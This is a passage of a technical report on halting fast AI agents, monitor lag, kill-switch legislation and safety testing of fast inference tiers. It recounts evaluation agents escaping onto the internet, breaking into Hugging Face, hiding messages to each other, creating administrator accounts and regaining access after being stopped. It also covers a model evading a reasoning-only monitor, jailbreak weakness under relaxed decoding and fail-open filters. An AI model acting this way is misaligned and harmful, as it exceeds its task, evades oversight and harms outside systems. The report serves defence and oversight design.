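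| An account | seconds to minutes | work under other accounts, scheduled tasks on the customer's machines |
| Credentials | seconds, or until temporary keys expire | access through keys the agent created or copied |
| Network access | seconds to minutes | programs on the isolated machine, anything the agent placed elsewhere |
| A whole model | minutes to days | everything above that runs without the model |

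After a stop, much of the work still running no longer needs the model. Once the harness has started a program, that program runs to its end even if the model generates nothing more. The agent may also have scheduled a task for the next morning or handed part of the work to a second agent with its own session.

A faster agent can leave more jobs queued when it is stopped, so the operator has to empty the queue as well as stop the agent. Suppose an agent adds a job to a queue at every step, and the queue runs one job at a time, taking 30 seconds for each. After ten minutes at 50 tokens per second, the agent has submitted 60 jobs and the queue has finished 20, so the remaining 40 will run for another 20 minutes after someone stops the agent. At 750 tokens per second, about 217 jobs remain after the same ten minutes, and they will run for nearly two hours.

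Cancelling an agent's credentials may also fail to stop it in time. Many services accept a temporary key until it expires, without checking with the issuer. If an operator cancels the agent's password, a key the agent obtained a minute earlier may keep working for hours. An agent with administrator rights can also create new accounts, which keep working after the operator cancels the old one. Stopping the agent does not recover data it has already sent out.

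An operator would usually revoke the agent's credentials and cut its network access at the same time as ending its session, and preserve the logs and storage. Wiping the machine is quicker, but it destroys the record of what else the agent started.

### A response that took days

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents in the tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test answers, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

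| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity; the evaluation continues |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
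| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases and begins containment |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved |

On 27 June, the activity was detected and responders traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff wrongly advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI acted within a day, but narrowly. It shut down the service that the agents had compromised, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the evaluations two days later. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

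The problem was partly that information did not reach the people who needed it. Agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal software store since May, and one OpenAI team had noticed, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the messages' significance. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

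Hugging Face ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Its security team cut network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the signals' priority or combined them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Other activity triggered OpenAI's own alert six days after the attack ended.

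#### Actions per hour

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The rates in the last column are Hugging Face's daily counts, as noze reports them, divided by the hours covered.

| Date | Recorded actions | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |
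| Whole period | about 17,600 | 163 |

A single agent that takes a step every 10 seconds would produce 360 actions an hour, more than twice the average for the whole attack. Yet about 700 agents took part, according to Greenblatt (2026), who worked on an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face's count is a minimum because it comes from logs on one outside machine that the agents had used. It doesn't measure how fast each agent worked, and OpenAI has not published the models' generation speed.

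By a rough estimate from the recorded times, OpenAI's alert on 19 July would have come too late to prevent the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face's systems even if the agents had worked at a quarter of their actual pace. The leak came at 04:38 on 11 July, 50 hours after the first recorded action. At four times the pace, it would have taken about 12.5 hours. At a quarter of the pace, it would have taken 200 hours and happened on 17 July.

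However, slower agents would probably have done less damage. At a quarter of the pace, by the time OpenAI began containment on 20 July they would have got only as far as they actually had by late 11 July, and roughly 5,000 of the recorded actions would not yet have happened. This assumes that every step slowed equally and that the alert still came on the same day.

Speed mattered more for Hugging Face, which had the shorter delay. About 58 hours, mostly over a weekend, passed between the first leak and the last action. At four times the pace, the agents would have finished the same work in about 14 hours, by Saturday evening. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a serious alert now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

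OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and it says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. If staff then took an hour to stop the evaluation, they would have been in time. Agents working four times as fast would have cut a day's warning to about six hours, which would still have been enough.

The incident is weak evidence about the safeguards on OpenAI's products, because OpenAI had switched them off to measure what the models could do. The agents ran without the production classifiers, the usual instructions to stay within bounds, or Auto-review. In later preliminary tests, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Models given the production version of Codex and its instructions were also over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task.

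#### Clearing up after the stop

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and shut down six sets of programs the agents had started. Ending the agents' sessions would not have removed any of these.

A day earlier, agents running a different model had found key material that the July attackers left in an internal store, and had used it to give themselves administrator access again. Stopping the original agents had not removed this means of access, so the second group did not have to recreate it.

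Shutting down the models took longer than shutting down the evaluation. By 23 July, staff reported that they had ended all work involving the research family, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version that was still receiving a little traffic. With 700 agents involved, stopping only one would achieve very little, and OpenAI is now developing a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by the type of work, agent or task.

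### What electronic trading adopted earlier

Well before AI companies, financial markets had to deal with programs that act faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012, a faulty order system at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013).

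Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. The company had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. As with OpenAI's alert of 27 June, Knight had a usable signal before most of the damage but no rule requiring a stop in response.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left for the market, such as one comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Even a loose check would have been triggered quickly. A broker may properly split a customer's order into many smaller ones, so suppose the limit had been 100 outgoing orders for each customer order. For Knight's 212 customer orders, that would have allowed 21,200 outgoing orders. At an even rate of about 1,500 per second, Knight would have reached that limit after 14 seconds.

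Knight's old code had a working stop. It counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that Knight later moved that function and never retested it. When the orders stopped, Knight still held shares it did not want, including about $3.5 billion worth in 80 companies, as Courthouse News reports from the SEC's order. Much of the cost of the failure therefore remained.

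Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, a 2010 rule that requires brokers with market access to have controls that address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit and capital limits (WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*). These controls are blocking checks because they act before an order reaches the exchange. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight, whose controls had failed despite the legal requirement to have them.

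Financial exchanges also pause trading. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the price of E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, fell about 5 percent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any (IFM, 2011). Selling pressure then eased and buyers returned.

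CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders supply the orders that led to the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the regulators reached a similar view. They explain that a pause gives traders time to rethink and algorithms time to reset (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). The program whose large sale had contributed to the fall kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but the pause still worked because others in the market had time to react.

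Unlike a market, an agent has no buyers ready to correct its mistakes, so a five-second pause helps only if a check runs during it. Trading orders are also easier to control than an agent's commands. Software can compare every order's price and quantity with a limit, while a short command may delete one file or a whole database. Exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades, but a company cannot undo an email it has sent. These differences favour holding the few kinds of action that can do serious damage until a check has finished, and setting simple numerical limits on the rest.

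### Setting the stop up in advance

#### Automatic pauses

An automatic pause doesn't wait for anyone to make a decision, because someone has set its trigger in advance. The trigger can be a monitor's verdict or something simpler, such as a count of refused requests. Most of the actions against Hugging Face failed, according to Fortune (2026), and Hugging Face warns that agents can quickly replace failed attempts. Claude Code and Codex have retry limits, and a harness could apply similar limits to such cases, for instance by pausing an agent after systems outside its task have refused 20 of its requests.

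A five-second pause is long enough for a reviewing model that needs three seconds. At 750 tokens per second, pausing once every 1,000 steps adds only 0.2 percent to the working time. If the review does not finish before the pause ends, the step should stay blocked.

OpenAI is building a system to end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short period. This would limit how long the decision can take.

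#### Limits on actions, speed and spending

A rate limit caps the damage that can build up while people are still deciding. If an agent may take r actions of a certain kind per minute and the whole chain takes T minutes, the agent can take at most

N = r × T

of them before it stops. With a limit of one external message per minute and a twenty-minute chain, the agent can send 20 messages on either tier. Without the limit, an agent that sent a message at every step could send 120 at 50 tokens per second and about 470 at 750. The limit belongs on the mail server or database that the agents share, because 700 agents with separate limits of one per minute could send 14,000 messages in the same time.

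The provider can also throttle the model by moving it to a slower tier while someone investigates. This slows an agent that makes quick tool calls far more than one that mostly waits for tests to finish. Throttling lets more legitimate work continue than a pause does, but a throttled agent can still run a destructive command.

Spending limits catch a different kind of failure, such as an agent stuck in a loop. A monthly cap is too coarse for this, because a fast agent may spend the whole amount in one night. An hourly or per-task cap stops it sooner. Spending limits don't help much against targeted harm, because a command that deletes a database costs almost nothing to generate.

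#### Permissions that expire

A permission that expires unless renewed will stop an agent even if the order to stop never arrives. Suppose the agent's access key lasts five minutes and the monitor has to approve each renewal. If the monitor crashes or an engineer cannot find the right control, the agent loses access within five minutes. In that time, the agent can take up to 30 steps at 50 tokens per second, or about 118 steps at 750 tokens per second, so keys on a fast tier must expire in about a quarter of the time to allow the same number of steps.

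During the July incident, agents obtained keys that were valid for a year, which is far too long to rely on expiry to cut off their access. Short lifetimes also fail if an agent can issue its own keys, as happened on 19 July. The operator then has to replace the signing key that all the others depend on, which may interrupt service for legitimate users.

#### Rehearsals

Knight's forgotten stop function is a good argument for practising shutdowns. In a rehearsal, a company could let a harmless agent queue jobs, start a helper and create a temporary account. Someone then orders a stop without warning, and the team records how long each of the five parts of the stop takes. An hour later, the team checks for anything still running. The rehearsal should run at the highest speed the company sells or uses because, as the queue calculation shows, a faster agent can leave more behind.

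The rehearsal should also include a weekend, a staff member who does not answer, and an order to withdraw a whole model. By rehearsing such an order, OpenAI might have learned earlier that it lacked a complete list of where its research models were running.

### What false stops cost

A stop is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of stopping for nothing. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of a false stop. The operator should stop if

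p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H)

If pausing one agent costs $100 and could prevent $100,000 in harm, the pause is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 0.1 percent chance of being real. In the earlier staffing example, even the more sensitive monitor, with fewer than one real danger in 100 flags, was well above that threshold. Withdrawing a whole model at a cost of $10 million to its customers would not be worthwhile for the same harm, even if the alarm were certain to be real. A weak alarm can therefore justify pausing one agent at once, but withdrawing the model would require evidence of a much larger harm.

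An agent stopped for ten minutes loses about four times as much work at 750 tokens per second as at 50. But if the alarm is real and the harm grows with each step, waiting ten minutes to stop the agent also allows four times as much damage. The threshold for stopping the agent therefore stays about the same, but a slow decision does more harm.

Some false stops do more than waste time. An agent halted halfway through restoring the shop's payment database could leave it worse than before. The harness can reduce this risk by letting short commands finish, or by grouping changes so that the database either completes or cancels them all. For essential services, the operator also needs a fallback, such as an older model or a manual procedure.

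Hugging Face experienced a false stop during the incident. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The staff then moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open model, on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face does not treat this as an argument against safeguards, but it advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Providers could also give verified incident responders a quick way to lift a block, since delays give the attacker more time.

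### US proposals for a shutdown duty

Several proposals in Congress would legally require that AI models can be stopped, or create a legal power to order a stop. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, so the bill did not begin as a response to that disclosure.

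The bill would require a developer to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. It covers commercial providers that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose computing cost exceeded $100 million. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

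Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) says the bill would also require developers to be able to throttle their models. The bill's text would only require the Secretary to consider mandating graduated measures, including lowering a model's inference rate and moving dependent work to a backup. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

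The bill sets no maximum time for a shutdown, so a company could have every required control and still take days to use them. The bill also might not have applied to the July incident. Its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, although that exclusion arguably ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The main model involved was for internal research only, while the bill targets companies that offer their technology to others.

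In mid-September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block, but the attempt failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, another Republican, objected because he wanted a better understanding of AI regulation first, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which supports his objection. The Senate did not hold a vote, so the outcome doesn't show how many senators support the idea. Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had their own AI bills, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three.

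A separate group of senators was negotiating a broader bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

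## Testing a fast tier before and after release

A company that moves an agent to a fast tier needs to know whether the model still refuses the same requests, whether the same checks still run, and whether they finish in time. Providers' documents cover only part of this, so the company has to test the rest.

### Is it the same model?

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast both ran on Cerebras wafers, but Spark was a reduced version of GPT-5.3-Codex, while Ultrafast ran the full GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety results for the full GPT-5.3-Codex are therefore weak evidence about Spark. OpenAI gave Spark the same safety training as its main models, ran the standard evaluations on it before release, and concluded that it had no plausible chance of reaching the company's "high" capability threshold in cybersecurity or biology. A weaker model can do less damage, but it may also get fewer safeguards,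 because OpenAI bases them partly on these thresholds.

Models with similar training can differ in how well they resist attacks. OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against its GPT-6 models with the production safeguards off. Astra, the largest, refused 97.3 percent of the high-risk biology attacks, while Luna, the fastest, refused 73.8 percent. The gap was smaller on cybersecurity attacks, where Astra refused 91.5 percent and Luna 87.5 percent, but the mid-range Sol refused only 79.8 percent. A customer who switches from Astra to Luna for speed has to repeat every safety test.

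Cerebras claims that Sol Ultrafast is faster than standard Sol with no loss of quality. Its evidence is a comparison of the two on GDP-Val, the benchmark of professional tasks. The company also ran a set of very hard exam questions, but it compared those results with Claude Fable 5's, so they cannot show whether the two versions of Sol match. Neither test measures refusals. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, also says that its fast mode runs the same model with the same quality. Its customers can check this more easily because they can run the same open weights themselves.

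Even when the weights are the same, some ways of speeding up a model change its output.

| Method | Same output in theory? |
|---|---|
| Faster memory or smaller batches | yes, apart from rounding |
| Speculative decoding with the strict acceptance rule | yes, apart from rounding |
| Speculative decoding with a relaxed rule | no |
| Lower numerical precision | no |
| A smaller or compressed model | no |

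#### Lower precision

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam language model at three levels of precision. The model refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7 percent at 8 bits, and 88.5 percent at 4 bits. It answered between 81.5 and 82.1 percent of harmless requests. These differences are small and go in both directions, so compression did no visible damage. But the figures for harmful requests combine all types of harm, so better handling of one type could hide worse handling of another.

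Other models have done worse. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports how often five models refused harmful medical requests. Two refused substantially less often at 4 bits than at 16. One was Meditron-7B, a medical model, whose rate fell from 10.2 to 7.3 percent. At 16 bits, the five models' rates ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 percent, so the choice of model affected refusals more than the precision did.

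Earlier audits differ even on whether compression makes a model more or less safe, and the effect depends on the model and the compression method, according to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). I would therefore not accept a result for one model and format as evidence about another. Individual answers can also change while the average stays the same, so testers should compare results prompt by prompt. Researchers have also built models that behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, which is a risk mainly for companies that download open models from publishers they don't know.

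#### Strict and relaxed speculative decoding

Under the strict rule, the small draft model in theory affects the speed but not the answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested this on small open models set to always choose the most probable token. Of 2,859 outputs, 90.7 percent were byte-for-byte identical with and without speculative decoding. Rounding explains the other 267, and automatic safety ratings differed for only ten of them. Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, and all 4,006 outputs matched those produced with the ordinary draft model.

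The evidence is strong for this setting but narrow. The largest model Kadadekar ran both with and without speculative decoding had about 3 billion weights, and the tests did not cover the random sampling that most chat services use.

A relaxed rule accepts more of the draft model's tokens in order to save time. One version adds a constant ε to the strict rule, so the probability of accepting a token becomes

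min(1, p(x) / q(x) + ε)

where p is the large model's probability and q the draft model's. Suppose a harmful request arrives, and the large model would open its answer with "Sure" 2 percent of the time, but the draft model would do so 40 percent of the time. The strict rule accepts the draft's "Sure" in 5 percent of cases, so 2 percent of answers begin that way. With ε at 0.2, the system accepts it in 25 percent of cases, and 10 percent of answers begin with "Sure". An answer that starts by agreeing is then likely to continue that way.

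In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six relaxed methods on two pairs of open models. They measured how much of the large model's advantage over the draft model each method kept. A score of 1 matches the large model alone, and 0 matches the draft model alone. The table gives the averages for the two pairs.

| Test | Strict rule | Relaxed rules |
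|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.91 and 1.02 | 0.68 and 0.78 |
| Resisting planted instructions | 0.92 and 0.98 | 0.70 and 0.76 |
| Writing code | 0.93 and 0.95 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 0.98 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.93 |

If the large model resisted 90 percent of attacks and the draft model 40 percent, a score of 0.7 would mean resisting 75 percent, so successful attacks would rise from 10 to 25 percent. The strict rule should score exactly 1, so its lowest score, 0.91, gives an idea of the noise. The relaxed rules score well below 0.91 on both security tests. Their averages include some very aggressive settings, and a cautious setting would lower the score less.

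The relaxed rules added little speed. On the mathematics problems, they made the models 1.82 and 1.85 times as fast on average, compared with 1.81 and 1.76 for the strict rule. Most of the harm came from the first few tokens, so Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter rule there and relax it later. In the best case, this cut successful attacks by 92.4 percent, and it kept nearly all the speed.

A fast tier can therefore do well on mathematics or professional work and still be easier to attack. The Sol Ultrafast announcements don't mention speculative decoding, so customers who need to know which rule applies have to ask.

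### Comparing two tiers from outside

Customers of a closed model can't repeat Kadadekar's byte-by-byte comparison. It requires setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and OpenAI does not accept that setting for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models now on Ultrafast. Customers have to compare refusal rates over many prompts instead.

Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a test with 20 prompts would rarely find one. An equivalence test, which Kadadekar also used, starts from the largest difference the company would accept, such as 3 percentage points. The tiers pass only if

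|p₁ − p₂| + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) < 0.03

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and n is the number of prompts sent to each tier. If both tiers refuse 90 percent, 541 prompts are enough only if the measured rates happen to be almost identical. With about 1,700 prompts per tier, two equally safe tiers would pass about 80 percent of the time.

The order of the prompts can also bias the results. OpenAI can apply a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers high-risk, and it can suspend them. If a tester sends hundreds of attacks to the standard tier and then repeats them on the fast tier, the fast tier may look safer only because OpenAI has since flagged the account. Mixing prompts to the two tiers in random order avoids this bias. The tester should also get the provider's agreement before starting.

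The test should use the same instructions and reasoning effort as the real service. Customers who buy a faster tier may also lower the reasoning effort, and lower effort can make a monitor less effective. OpenAI told Astra to break out of a sandbox secretly, and at low reasoning effort Astra was better at evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. A monitor that also read Astra's actions caught it every time.

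### What providers disclose about safeguards

OpenAI's August announcement of Ultrafast, the article by Cerebras and Harris's article on Astra Ultrafast do not discuss filters, monitors or other safeguards. These are product announcements, and OpenAI usually describes its safeguards by model, so the omission is not evidence that the safeguards are missing.

Other documents suggest that the checks do apply to fast tiers. According to Astra's system card, misalignment monitoring covers "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment, and the two-tier scan covers all conversations. The card lists no exception for fast tiers. OpenAI added the Cerebras hardware for Codex-Spark to the same serving system as the rest of its models, so checks built into that system are more likely to apply to Codex-Spark too.

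| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Codex-Spark announcement | safety training and evaluation before release | which filters and monitors run |
| Sol Ultrafast announcement | speed, uses and hardware | all runtime safeguards |
| Astra system card | checks by model and type of use | whether lag or error rates differ on Ultrafast |
| Misalignment monitoring guide | coverage by interface | lag, and any difference between tiers |
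| Fast mode guide | speed, price and rate limits | all runtime safeguards |

OpenAI also makes firmer promises about speed than about safety checks. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers some enterprise customers service credits if generation misses its latency target, but it sets no latency target for safety checks. A customer could ask for one in the contract, along with written confirmation that the same classifiers run at the same thresholds and an explanation of what happens when a classifier times out.

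A published lag figure can understate how long an action waits for review if the lag is counted from the end of the session. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's internal monitor reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. An action taken ten minutes into a two-hour session could therefore wait up to 140 minutes for review. If a fast agent finished the same session in half an hour, the longest wait for that action would fall to about 57 minutes, but in both cases the agent would finish the whole session before the review was complete.

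### When a check is late

Microsoft's Azure fails open, even in blocking mode. If its filter is down or too slow, the unfiltered answer arrives with an error where the filter's results would normally be. An application that ignores this error treats the unfiltered text as approved. To fail closed, the application can look for the error, hold the text and run another check.

Heavy load makes late checks much more common, but the increase is hard to see in the median. The table applies the queueing model used earlier for a single human reviewer to a hypothetical filter that takes 10 milliseconds per check on average, in a system that stops waiting after 250 milliseconds.

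| Share of time the filter is busy | Median time | Slowest 1% take at least | Checks that time out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 ms | 58 ms | almost none |
| 80% | 35 ms | 230 ms | 0.7% |
| 90% | 69 ms | 461 ms | 8% |
| 95% | 139 ms | 921 ms | 29% |

With the step times used earlier, agents on the fast tier send work to the filter about four times as often, which would raise its load from 20 to 80 percent. At that load, the median check would still take only 35 milliseconds, but the slowest checks would be close to the time limit. If traffic grew by another eighth, the filter would time out on one check in twelve.

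If the system fails open at that point, a filter that catches 90 percent of harmful text when it runs will catch only about 83 percent overall. Attackers can lower this further without fooling the filter, by delaying it with very long inputs or a flood of requests. If the system fails closed, a time-out stops the answer instead. Even at 80 percent load, this would affect about 10 percent of answers with 16 checks, assuming time-outs are independent.

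A fast tier leaves time for a better option, which is to retry a failed check on another copy of the filter. A 160-token answer takes about three seconds less to write at 750 tokens per second than at 50. The system could spend almost all of that time on the retry and still deliver the answer sooner than the standard tier. If the second check also fails, the system can fail closed. For an agent's irreversible actions, it should fail closed from the start.

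### What to measure

| Measurement | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Monitor lag, median and 99th percentile | time from releasing the text or action to receiving the verdict |
| Tokens and actions released before a verdict | a count from the application's own log |
| Time-out rate | share of checks that miss their deadline, with failures open and closed counted separately |
| Detection rate at full speed | share of planted attacks caught before a set limit, on the live tier at peak load |
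| Time from alarm to effective stop | time until the last job, helper agent and access key stops working |

A company should count an agent's actions, because a calculated figure can be far too low. GPT-6 models can now keep working while a slow tool runs instead of waiting for each result. At 400 tokens per step and 750 tokens per second, an agent that never waited would take 112 steps in a minute instead of 24. Real agents will usually fall between these figures, because many steps depend on the previous result.

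Testing the filter offline on stored text gives it unlimited time, so its detection rate has to be measured on the live service. Customers who monitor Astra's reasoning themselves receive only summaries of it, and they should also measure how often those summaries are missing. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

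The company needs its own log because OpenAI warns that its safety alerts are not a complete audit history. For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, the service tier in the log will appear as "priority", the old name for Fast mode, so a search for "fast" would miss it.

### A worked acceptance test

Suppose an online shop wants to move its support agents from 50 to 750 tokens per second. The numbers in this example are invented. The shop sets its limits first, then sends 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests to each tier in random order. It also plants 400 dangerous actions in simulated tasks on each tier, runs 20,000 blocking checks at the expected peak load, and orders 20 unannounced stops.

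| Measurement | Limit | Standard | Fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | within 3 points | 91.0% | 90.4% | pass |
| Harmless requests answered | within 3 points | 97.0% | 96.8% | pass |
| Monitor lag, median | 5 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | pass |
| Monitor lag, 99th percentile | 20 s | 9 s | 48 s | fail |
| Actions before a verdict, 99th percentile | 8 | 1 | 19 | fail |
| Blocking checks timed out | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.7% | fail |
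| Planted actions caught in time | at least 92% | 94% | 89% | fail |
| Alarm to effective stop, slowest of 20 | 15 s | 11 s | 12 s | pass |

The model itself passes. Its refusal rate is 0.6 points lower on the fast tier, and the equivalence formula adds a margin of 1.5 points, for a total of 2.1. The median lag also looks fine, so a company that measured only refusal rate and median lag would have released the tier.

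The shop should delay the release because of the 99th percentile. The monitor eventually flagged 376 of the 400 planted actions on each tier, but on the fast tier 20 of those flags came after the agent had taken more than eight further actions. Retraining the monitor would not help, because it is as accurate as before. The median is good but the tail is very slow, which points to a queue, so the shop needs more copies of the monitor and the filter.

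After doubling both, the shop repeats the whole test. The 99th-percentile lag falls to 14 seconds, enough time for an agent to take five actions before a verdict. Ten of the 20,000 blocking checks (0.05 percent) time out, and the monitor catches 93 percent of the planted actions in time. The tier can now go live. If the shop couldn't afford the extra copies, it could still release the tier for agents whose actions are all easy to undo. It should not raise the limits to fit the first set of results.

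The shop also needs to test how its software handles a response that is stopped early. OpenAI's monitor can end a response partway through, so an application that checks for errors only at the start may treat a partial answer as complete. Another application may automatically retry the blocked task, which OpenAI tells developers not to do. The shop can simulate the error and check that its software takes no further actions.

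### Repeating the test after release

A fast tier can change without a new name or model number. Harris reports that OpenAI uses its own models to keep improving the software that runs Astra on Nvidia GPUs. Each improvement could change timing or rounding. OpenAI also moves requests over gradually when a customer makes Fast mode the default for a project, so a test on the first day may measure mostly standard service.

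A small fixed test can run every day. With 200 harmful prompts and a normal refusal rate of 90 percent, the daily result varies by about 4 points by chance and the weekly average by about 1.6, so a real fall of 3 points would usually show up within a week. Lag and time-outs can be measured on every real request, without special prompts, and an alert on 99th-percentile lag can go off within minutes.

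The shop should rerun the full acceptance test after changing the model, hardware, filter or chunk size, or after a large increase in traffic. It should also decide in advance which results will trigger a return to standard speed for its agents, and have software make the switch. This immediately reduces the load on the checks while the agents keep working.
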